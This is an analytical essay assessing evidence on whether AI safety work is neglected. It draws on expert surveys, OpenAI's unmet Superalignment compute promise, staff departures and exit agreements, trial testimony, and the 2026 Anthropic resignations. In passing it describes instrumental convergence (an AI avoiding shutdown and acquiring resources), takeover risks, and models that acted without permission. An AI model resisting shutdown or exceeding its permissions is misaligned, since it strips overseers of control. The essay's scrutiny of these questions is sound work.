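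Most researchers can hold a view and still know little about the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested this by asking AI experts how familiar they were with basic ideas in AI safety. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at the NeurIPS conference, along with about 100 PhD students, some 20 personal contacts on LinkedIn and researchers from the Cambridge AI safety fellowship that funded the survey. About 10% responded, 111 people in all.

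About 78% of respondents agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" (the results table has 77%). Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample. Even if all of them agreed, roughly 75% of the other respondents did too, so there was a majority without them.

Agreement with this statement means little, however, because it commits nobody to spending anything, and 43% of respondents also agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. Since 77% agreed with the first statement, at least a fifth must have agreed with both. They could think, for instance, that the risk is exaggerated in public but still deserves some professional attention. Only 17% agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time, a result that bears more directly on safety effort.

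Field then asked about instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals whatever their main goal is. A system told to maximize a factory's output, for example, has a reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire more resources, although nobody gave it either aim. The idea is central to the argument that advanced AI could become dangerous without anyone intending it. Only 21% of respondents knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. (Field's abstract says that just 21% "had heard of" it, which overstates the ignorance.)

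This lowers the value of the majority's opinion about loss of control. Someone who hasn't encountered the main argument for a danger is poorly placed to judge how likely it is, or how much research would reduce it. They may agree that researchers should be concerned out of general prudence, or because famous colleagues have publicly said so. In the second case, a thousand answers might contain little more information than the few opinions they repeat. The problem is less serious for other harms, such as deepfakes or biased hiring software, because people can have an informed view of them without knowing about instrumental convergence.

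In another respect, the unfamiliarity makes the majority more credible. Critics suspect that these surveys overrepresent safety enthusiasts, who would know the vocabulary. Most of Field's respondents didn't know it, so their concern can't come from long study of the safety literature.

Field suggests that skepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, since people who knew the concepts worried more. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. If Field is right, a better-informed profession would want even more safety work.

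There are good reasons to doubt this explanation. People who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, which would produce the same pattern. The sample also includes safety researchers, who know the terms and are worried. About 25 people were familiar with scalable oversight, so even a handful of safety researchers among them could shift the result a lot. Knowing about instrumental convergence was also only weakly correlated (0.23) with rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, which means that familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

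Field's own experiment doesn't support the explanation either. Respondents read one of four randomly assigned passages. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Opinions moved slightly toward concern, but too little to rule out chance. By then 87 people remained, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. The reading also took just five minutes, so the experiment was a poor test of how knowing the field would affect opinions.

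About half of the respondents (51%) agreed that drives toward self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Many of them had evidently met the idea, or worked it out, without learning the term.

### Safety leaders, security professionals and foreign-policy experts

Other polls have chosen respondents for their concern or their position. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leaders of work on existential risk, polled attendees, 59 of whom let them publish their answers. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%.

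That figure is close to useless as evidence about the risk, because people who thought the risk negligible would not have attended. One critic objected that the organizers had invited people partly because they already agreed and had recommended memos by prominent members of the same circle. The organizers then presented the poll as the view of safety leaders in general, the critic said, though the critic guessed that this circle does perhaps 30% of the thinking about existential risk and AI safety. An organizer accepted that the group was selected for its focus on existential risk, but replied that attendees' votes had soon determined which memos were prominent and that many people had probably answered the poll before reading them.

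Some answers were not what one would expect from such a group, which makes them more informative. Respondents leaned slightly toward the existential risk community devoting less to the danger of AI systems seizing power on their own, while 43 of the 59 wanted it to devote more to the danger of people using AI to seize power. When they chose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% picked technical safety research, which ranked tenth out of 14. Advocacy and policy work ranked first.

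None of this contradicts the 70% of AI researchers who wanted more safety research, because the summit question was about how one community should divide its own resources, while the AI Impacts question was about society. But it does show how much the answers depend on whether more resources for one thing mean fewer for another. The same critic suspected that some attendees had voted for more of everything while others had assumed a fixed budget, in which case the averages mix answers to two different questions. In their memos, attendees also broadly agreed that the field is short of talented people, not money. If so, staff numbers would measure any shortfall better than dollars.

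The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed national security professionals between April and July 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) reports that the institute invited 350 people, found through professional networks and participants' suggestions, and that 111 completed the survey. The response rate of 32% is higher than in any of the surveys of researchers, but it is little help in judging bias, because the institute chose whom to invite. Most respondents (87%) had worked for the US government. The project was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

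The survey's best-known result is that 61% put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and stated how high a probability society should accept in exchange for the benefits of leading in AI. Only 56 people gave concrete answers to both questions. Of these, 45% put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 16% put it in the same range and 39% put it lower. The 16% who chose the same range for both could think the risk is above or below their limit, so the survey doesn't establish that a majority thinks the risk is too high.

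The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), gives the 61% figure without mentioning that it is based on half of the respondents. Its title comes from a remark by one respondent. It also states that 33% of respondents expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, but 33% was the median probability that respondents gave to that outcome.

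Even so, these two questions come closer to measuring the social optimum than any in the researcher surveys, because respondents had to weigh a risk against a benefit. But the questions left out what would have to be given up to lower the risk. Someone who accepts a 1% risk but expects a 5% risk might want a slower race, a bigger research budget or an international treaty, and might also believe that none of them would work. The benefit was AI leadership, so the result is relevant mainly to the pace claim. So is the finding that 59% named the speed of response as one of the most significant gaps in defending against AI threats.

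The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank and membership organization, surveyed foreign-policy experts at about the same time. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses, 237 of them complete, from people recruited among CFR's members and an international network of similar institutes. About 39% of those who answered the demographic questions rated themselves familiar or deeply familiar with technical developments in AI.

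Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, summarize the results under the heading "Experts Agree That Governance Is Failing", partly because only 5% expected domestic institutions to keep up with AI. In the questionnaire, the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI and the Next Global Order*, respondents predicted how well institutions in different countries will have kept pace by 2035, which doesn't establish that governance is failing now. The question was in the third section, which about a third of the respondents never reached. One of the options was "neither lagging nor keeping pace", so the other 95% did not all predict failure. The survey also had no question about whether companies or governments put enough effort into safety. The forecast supports the pace claim as Fudenberg and Koh modeled it, with the readiness of institutions limiting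 how fast AI can safely advance.

None of these surveys tested the claim that AI safety is neglected, and few respondents could have judged it from experience. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on AI risk, only nine of whom were from frontier AI companies.

| Survey | Population | Answers (response rate) | Question | Result | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
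| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | Authors of AI papers | 4,260 analyzed (4.3%) | Greatest worry about AI, in own words | 3.4% existential risk, 10.6% malicious use | None directly |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Machine-learning researchers | 524 | Should safety have more priority? | 68% more | Spending |
| Field, published 2025 | Mostly conference authors and PhD students | 111 (about 10%) | Should technical researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 77–78% agree | Spending, weakly |
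| Summit poll, February 2026 | Invited leaders in existential risk | 59 | Should the community spend more or less on each problem? | 73% more on human takeover using AI, slight lean to less on takeover by AI | Spending, within one community |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 2026 | US national security professionals | 111 (32%), 56 for this result | Is the risk of catastrophe above an acceptable level? | 45% above, 16% in the same range | Mainly pace |
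| Brandt and Segal, 2026 | Foreign-policy experts | 362, of which 237 complete | Will institutions have kept pace with AI by 2035? | 5% yes | Pace |

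## The OpenAI departures and open letter of 2024

Few respondents to these surveys had seen a frontier AI company's safety work from the inside. In 2024, current and former OpenAI staff began to describe the company's safety work in public. Readers could compare one of their complaints with OpenAI's promise to give a specific share of its computing power to safety research.

### The promise of 20%

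On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a co-founder, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which they wrote, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to the problem over four years. Leike commented on Twitter that 20% was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

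OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would shrink as a share of the total as the company bought more chips. If capacity doubled every year, it would be only 2.5% of the total by July 2026. Some of it could also have gone to other teams, because OpenAI described Superalignment as its main bet on the problem but expected "many teams to contribute".

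The schedule was unclear too. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites a person familiar with the team's work who said that nobody told the team how to calculate the figure. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the commitment left to the fourth year. The table shows what each reading would have required, as a percentage of one year's computing at OpenAI's July 2023 capacity.

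| Reading of the promise | Total over four years | Due by mid-May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in each year | 80% | 17% |
| 5% in each year | 20% | 4.3% |
| 1–2% a year for three years, the rest in the fourth | 20% | 0.9–1.7% |

The last column matters because OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, a little over ten months after announcing it.

### The departures and the missing chips

Sutskever announced on May 14, 2024 that he was leaving. Leike followed at once, posting only "I resigned", as Fortune (2024) reported. Sutskever did not complain about safety at the time, though people often cite the two departures together as a protest about it. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". Another possible reason for his departure is that he had voted with other board members in November 2023 to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back in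 charge within days.

Leike explained his resignation on May 17. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, an online discussion that logged the statements as they appeared, reproduces much of what he wrote. He said he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's "core priorities" for quite some time. He wanted OpenAI to spend much more of its "bandwidth" on preparing for the next generations of models, including on security, monitoring and alignment. He wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

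Leike made a version of the spending claim about a single company, along with a broad form of the neglect claim. He gave no figures and did not mention the 20% commitment. Reports that OpenAI had fallen short of it came from other people, most of them anonymous.

About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never got close to 20%. Its computing power came from the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter, and they routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between reviews. According to these sources, Bob McGrew, a vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

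The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five backed Leike's account and said the trouble got worse after the failed attempt to remove Altman. If they are right, the team suffered because Sutskever, who had the standing to argue for its budget, stopped coming to work. One source said the team had been short of computing power from the start. If that is true, the company may never have intended to deliver on the schedule the team expected.

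These accounts are fairly good evidence that the team was short of computing power, since people generally know whether they got the chips they asked for, even if they can only guess at their managers' motives. But the team had about 25 members when it closed, so the six sources had probably discussed the problem with one another, which makes their similar accounts weaker evidence than six independent ones. Kahn also doesn't report how often managers refused other teams. If chips were scarce, managers may have refused every team. They might also have refused this team because they thought its research plan was unpromising, without caring any less about safety.

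It is also unclear whether OpenAI had broken its promise by then. Giving the team "nothing close to 20%" would be a breach if the team was due 20% every year. If it was due 5% a year, it should have received about 4% by mid-May, but Kahn's sources gave no figure to show whether it did. If most of the commitment was due in the fourth year, OpenAI owed very little by then. But OpenAI closed the team, so Superalignment itself would never get the rest.

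Altman replied to Leike that he was "right we have a lot more to do; we are committed to doing it." 10News also reports that OpenAI confirmed it had disbanded the team and was spreading its members across its other research. The next day Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, posted a longer statement. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes their remark that making a new technology safe for the first time "isn't easy". They stressed rigorous testing of each new model and accepted that some releases might have to wait until they met the company's safety standard. The statement did not mention the 20% or the refused requests.

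Altman agreed with his critic that OpenAI should do more but, like the researchers who answered "more" in the surveys, did not say how much. The four years run until July 2027, so other teams could in principle still use the computing power that Superalignment never received. In May 2026, OpenAI declined to comment on its current approach to AGI alignment for the TechCrunch article *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

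Kahn counts at least six other safety researchers who had left OpenAI in the preceding months. This number is hard to interpret without knowing the turnover among other staff. Not all of them left in protest. Fortune notes that one, Leopold Aschenbrenner, was reportedly fired for leaking information.

### A shortfall from a promise

Suppose that internal records proved OpenAI had delivered much less than it promised. They still wouldn't show how far the company was from the social optimum. The distance has two parts:

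optimum − delivered = (optimum − promised) + (promised − delivered)

Records could show whether OpenAI gave its safety team the computing power it promised, but judging whether the team got too little also requires knowing the optimal share. To take invented numbers, if OpenAI promised 20% and delivered 4%, it fell 16 points short of its promise. The team's share would be 6 points below an optimum of 10%, 36 points below an optimum of 40%, and 1 point above an optimum of 3%. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had worked on safety at OpenAI, asks in *Openness on OpenAI* what fraction of its computing power a company should set aside for alignment research, and says he doesn't know.

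The promise is arguably a minimum. In the worked model at the start, the level of safety spending that is best for a company is below the social optimum. If OpenAI judged that 20% was best for OpenAI, the social optimum should be higher, and any shortfall from the promise would understate the shortfall from that optimum.

The argument depends on OpenAI having chosen 20% because it thought the research was worth that much. OpenAI didn't explain the figure in the announcement, which it also used to recruit machine-learning researchers, and a large round number would have helped to attract them. A company can promise more than it considers worth spending if the promise brings in staff and goodwill. The 20% is therefore weak evidence of the optimal share, though it is good evidence of what OpenAI wanted people to believe about its priorities.

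Even if OpenAI had delivered everything it promised, the risk might not have fallen much. In Gan's simulation, catastrophe was still more likely than not after labs raised the share of resources they devoted to safety by 20 percentage points.

### The exit agreements

The week Leike resigned, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to disparage the company, which helped explain why so few former employees had criticized it. According to Kahn, anyone who signed and then criticized OpenAI, or even acknowledged that the clause existed, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Anyone who refused to sign would lose it too. For many employees, the equity was worth more than their salary. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI gave some of them just a week to decide.

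Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement. He expected to give up equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He said he quit because he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI".

Altman apologized on May 18, saying that he hadn't known about the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The threat may still have pressured people to sign. If nearly everyone did, OpenAI had little occasion to carry it out, and a person close to the company told Vox that they knew of nobody before Kokotajlo who had refused. Vox soon obtained documents containing the equity terms, signed by Altman and other executives. He may have signed them without reading them closely, but his signature makes it harder to believe that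 he hadn't known.

On May 23, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not canceled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that this released most of them from the non-disparagement clauses. According to Quartz, the exception was agreements in which the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. On OpenAI's account, Kokotajlo did not lose his equity. His refusal is just as telling, because he expected to lose it when he made the decision.

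Few people would give up most of their wealth to make an accusation they didn't believe, so a complaint made at a high financial cost is harder to dismiss as self-serving. But the person making it can still be wrong. How much the cost strengthens the complaint as evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely someone would be to make the complaint at that cost if it were true than if it were false.

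Suppose that 10% of a company's safety staff would think it reckless if it was, and that 5% would think so even if it wasn't, because they were worried before they joined. Another 5% would make the accusation without believing it, perhaps because of a grudge. If speaking out carries no penalty, 15% of staff accuse a reckless company and 10% accuse a careful one, a ratio of 1.5. A heavy financial penalty stops the insincere accusers and raises the ratio to 10/5, or 2. (This assumes that the penalty deters an equal share of the sincere accusers at both companies.) A still heavier penalty would not raise the ratio further, because the remaining accusers are all sincere, including the mistaken ones.

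The information behind Kokotajlo's testimony is uneven. His main judgment was a forecast of how OpenAI would behave when it got close to AGI, which nobody could observe in 2024. He told Fortune (2024) that the removal of three safety-focused board members in November 2023 had "sealed the deal" for him, though he had no access to what happened behind the scenes. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on AGI risks, and said that the communications and lobbying teams had a growing say over what was appropriate to publish. That account is more useful because other researchers could say whether it happened to them.

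Leike's incentives were mixed. He gave up an executive position, but he had led the team that was short of chips, and managers often think their own team deserves more. His views seem to have lasted, since he signed a statement in 2026 by AI company employees on the pace of development.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven, including Kokotajlo, gave their names, and six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

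The signers asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or retaliate by interfering with vested equity or similar benefits.
2. They would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
3. They would support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns in public, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
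4. They would not retaliate against staff who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed.

The fourth demand was the most ambitious, but the signers accepted that staff should first raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organization, once there was an adequate way to do so. They wanted these commitments because ordinary whistleblower protections focused on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. OpenAI had met part of the first demand twelve days before the letter, when it released most of its former staff from non-disparagement agreements.

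The letter's signers did not estimate how much safety effort was missing or accuse any particular company of skipping a particular test. Someone who thought OpenAI's safety budget was about right could have signed on to all four demands. The signers came closest to saying that companies spend too little on safety when they wrote that companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They also wrote that companies know far more than the public about how adequate their protective measures are. If so, outsiders can't tell whether safety effort is adequate.

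Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* points out that few specifics came with the letter. Kokotajlo's one concrete complaint in the accompanying press coverage was that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. OpenAI said it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest A.I. systems".

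Platformer suggests that confidentiality agreements may have kept the signers from saying more. That is plausible, given the terms OpenAI had imposed until the month before. But the allegations would be just as thin if the signers had nothing worse to report, so their thinness is very weak evidence either way.

### Under oath

The Bing complaint came up again in court. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI in 2015 and later started a rival, xAI, had sued Altman and the company, accusing them of betraying its nonprofit mission. In April 2025, twelve former employees submitted a brief that accused OpenAI of abandoning that mission. Fortune (2025) reports that one former researcher, Todor Markov, also submitted a three-page declaration. A person who lies in such a declaration risks prosecution, but nobody questions them when they submit it. At the trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of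 2026, lawyers who wanted to discredit the witnesses cross-examined them.

Rosie Campbell joined OpenAI in 2021 and worked on its AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. She testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. Before she testified to this under oath and by name, the complaint had been described as something "some employees believed." Her testimony directly supports the neglect claim, but only for a single case. Campbell said that the model itself was not a huge risk, and that she wanted to establish reliable procedures before more powerful models arrived.

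TechCrunch also reports that, when questioned by OpenAI's lawyers, she acknowledged that building AGI probably required a lot of funding, which weakens the inference that a commercial turn must betray the mission. She also agreed that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. Critics rarely volunteer such points in a resignation post, and these concessions make her other statements more credible. However, the comparison with xAI doesn't show whether OpenAI does enough on safety from society's standpoint, because both companies could be doing too little.

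Testimony under oath can still be misremembered or misreported. According to Piedmont Exedra, Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve both her team and Superalignment, but OpenAI had already confirmed the end of Superalignment in May.

The court also heard from Murati, who had not responded to Kahn in 2024. In a sworn video deposition, she said that Altman had once falsely claimed that lawyers had cleared a model to bypass an internal safety board, according to Particle News. Her testimony is hard to attribute to partisanship for the safety teams, since Kahn's sources had named her among those involved in refusing Superalignment's requests. But she had clashed with Altman over other matters. In Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she describes him as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to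 another person".

Fortune (2026) reported that Altman rejected testimony that portrayed him as dishonest and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". He and Murati contradicted each other under oath, so the oath alone can't settle which of them is right. Tasha McCauley, who was on the board that fired Altman, also testified that its members doubted they could trust what he told them. Her testimony makes Murati's account more believable, but the two accounts are not fully independent because Murati herself had complained to the board about Altman.

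Sutskever testified that Superalignment had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. He had conflicting incentives, because he had founded a competing lab but still held a stake in OpenAI that he valued at about $7 billion, as Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026) reported. Testimony that hurt OpenAI could have cost him a lot of money.

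Expert witnesses need separate treatment because they can sound like insiders. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a nonprofit board should not tolerate a chief executive who releases a model without a safety review and falsely says that none was needed. According to Piedmont Exedra, he was responding to facts that Musk's lawyer had asked him to assume. He did not know whether such conduct had happened. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour.

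Russell, who endorsed the letter, also testified as an expert for Musk and supported the claim about pace. He said each company feels it has to be in the race and so "can't stop and solve the safety problem", which he thought some employees would like to do. The Verge's *Sure is lucky that mentions of Grok’s safety issues got limited* quotes the remark. Although he was under oath, his statement about the employees was an outsider's impression.

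The trial was a poor place to find out whether OpenAI's safety effort was adequate, because the lawyers chose witnesses and questions to win a case about a charity's obligations. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers early on that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", as SecurityWeek reported, and she limited what Russell could say about existential threats. Musk conceded that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk" and that xAI had the same problem, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. Neither TechCrunch nor Piedmont Exedra reports any figure from Campbell for how much computing power OpenAI's safety teams received.

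On May 18, after two hours of deliberation, the jury rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure (Fortune, 2026), so the verdict is not evidence for or against what Campbell, Murati and the others said about safety.

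## The resignations from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Former employees' public criticism of frontier AI companies had mostly been about OpenAI. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Anthropic, which people who had quit OpenAI founded in 2021, had largely avoided such criticism. Then Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives".

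He posted the seven-post thread on Tuesday, September 8, 2026. Nolan gives the day as Monday, but the Associated Press report carried by MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), gives it as Tuesday. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post that quotes much of the thread, also dates it to the evening of September 8, Pacific time.

### What Coxon alleged

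Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from a vast body of text before developers shape its behavior. That work makes models more capable, so he was not a safety researcher, although ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) calls him one. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that only the last four months were at Anthropic. Paddo cites a report that he joined in July, which would mean he was there for ten weeks at most.

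He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. If he is right, persuasion might help at OpenAI but would do little at Anthropic, where only a restraint that also binds rivals, like the common rule in Gan's model, would remove the reason to race.

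Coxon's main evidence was what he had heard from colleagues. He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could kill everyone this decade, and that executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than to the press. He told ABC News that the big risks came up in conversation perhaps a couple of times a week, and more often in recent months. Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*, relaying an interview he gave to the Wall Street Journal, adds that phrases such as "crunch time" and "endgame" had become common inside the labs. He thought humans could lose control of events by the end of 2027.

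In the Axios interview, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." This combines the claim about pace with a prediction that neglect will follow. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that he called both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, not fake.

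Coxon suggested "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities" and wrote that the endgame should not start from "a private company's Slack", so Fortune's (2026) complaint that he left the public unsure what to do next is a little unfair. But he does not seem to have said who would impose the ban, how long it would last or under what conditions it would end. He also gave no figures for staff, money or computing power, so nobody can measure a gap from his account.

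Anthropic's employees must stay six months before any of their equity vests, and Coxon left two months short of that. He may have given up a lot of money, since Nolan reports that Anthropic was preparing a stock-market listing at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Coxon told Axios that he had nothing left to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". However, he still owns equity in OpenAI, so his criticism of OpenAI could cost him money, while his criticism of Anthropic hurts OpenAI's main rival.

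He knew the most about the charge against OpenAI, where he had spent more than two and a half years. But most of the colleagues who supported him by name were from Anthropic.

### Agreement from people who stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the same night that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. (CNN's *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reverses this, giving the figure as under 10%.) In the rest of his post, reproduced in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to have one. His forecast was about systems that don't exist yet, and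 in a follow-up he pointed to Anthropic's own risk report, which rates the danger from present systems as low.

Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight research team at Anthropic, posted a longer account in a personal capacity. Marks wrote that developers continue despite the risk because of commercial incentives and a belief that they are racing less responsible rivals. He said developers have methods that "nudge AIs towards better behavior" but none that reliably align them. The plan, insofar as there is one, he wrote, is to make AIs good enough at alignment training to align their successors. A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

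This open support was new. All four serving OpenAI employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024 had stayed anonymous, but Hubinger and Marks gave their names even though they had jobs and relationships with their managers to protect. Coxon had reported secondhand that insiders were privately afraid. Hubinger and Marks were two of those insiders, and by reporting their own beliefs they turned part of his account into direct testimony. Hubinger's admission that there was no plan carries particular weight because such a plan falls within his own field of responsibility.

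Neither Hubinger nor Marks repeated the accusation that Anthropic behaves irresponsibly. Hubinger defended the company's efforts, and Marks wrote that he works there because he hopes to make extinction less likely. Both men's statements are consistent with the view that Anthropic should keep building. Hubinger's are harder to reconcile with the view that society's safety effort is already at the optimum, because a risk that large would justify much more spending unless the extra work would achieve almost nothing (a very small k in the worked model).

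The four men's agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they all worked for the same company. It attracts people who already worry about AI, and the four had heard much the same arguments and studied the same incidents. If the company's common outlook is mistaken, it could mislead all of them. An equally worried researcher at a company without that culture would have added more evidence.

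The same problem affects Marks's claim that "in general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are," for which he gave no figures. Senior staff may be more worried because they see unreleased models and internal test results. But at Anthropic they are also more likely to have joined early, when concern about safety was a main reason to choose a small company over OpenAI. An anonymous staff survey that recorded both rank and joining date could distinguish between these explanations. Among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, seniority made little difference to answers about extremely bad outcomes, which is slight evidence against the idea that experience alone makes people more worried.

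Nolan compares Hubinger's estimate with the 2022 AI Impacts survey, in which the typical respondent gave a 10% chance of catastrophe when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. The figures are similar partly by coincidence, because the survey question set no deadline and counted severe disempowerment as well as extinction. Hubinger's estimate is more alarming, since he gave more than 10% for extinction alone within ten years. The Next Web notes that this is one person's opinion about an unprecedented event, and plenty of serious researchers put the figure far lower.

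### Why the thread spread

By September 13, according to paddo, Coxon's first post had 169 million views, compared with about 6 million for Leike's resignation in 2024. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, argues that the post's reach is not evidence that Coxon is more credible than earlier critics. Public opinion had turned against data centers during 2026, so people were more willing to listen. Lichtenberg also cites work by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true.

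Another commentator, Zvi Mowshowitz, called the episode a preference cascade, in which people reveal opinions they already held once others have made it safe to do so. If he is right, each reply is evidence of a separately held view, whereas agreement from people who copied Coxon would add nothing. Marks, at least, fits Mowshowitz's description, because he had signed an employees' letter in July asking for ways to slow development.

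### The companies' replies and the charge of advertising

An Anthropic spokesperson told CNN that the company had "always been transparent" about AI's benefits and risks, and that few rivals had safeguards as strong. Paddo reports that OpenAI gave no comment to three outlets. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the time "calls for extreme caution", and two of its safety staff said in a personal capacity that the labs should slow down. These three seem to have grasped the stakes, but they don't refute Coxon's charge, which was about the staff in general.

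Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went much further on September 12, when he published an essay calling for a slower pace. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes his argument that an extra year or two, if developers used it to advance alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. James's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman Agree With Anthropic Boss* (2026) reports that Altman and Musk said they agreed. The next day Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

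Paddo thinks this agreement covers only the diagnosis. Coxon had suggested a ban on improving capabilities, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon was more positive, telling ABC News that the essay was "a substantial step". Amodei's agreement mainly supports the claim about pace, where rivals limit what one company can do, because a chief executive who thought his own company spent too little on safety could raise the budget. Nolan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without permission, but also that OpenAI had begun training a significantly more powerful model on August 28.

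Critics suspect that such warnings are a form of advertising. As Axios summarizes their view, Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate their products' power to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favor large incumbents. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Coxon's description of coming systems that can "revolutionize any field overnight" resembles the language companies use to attract investors.

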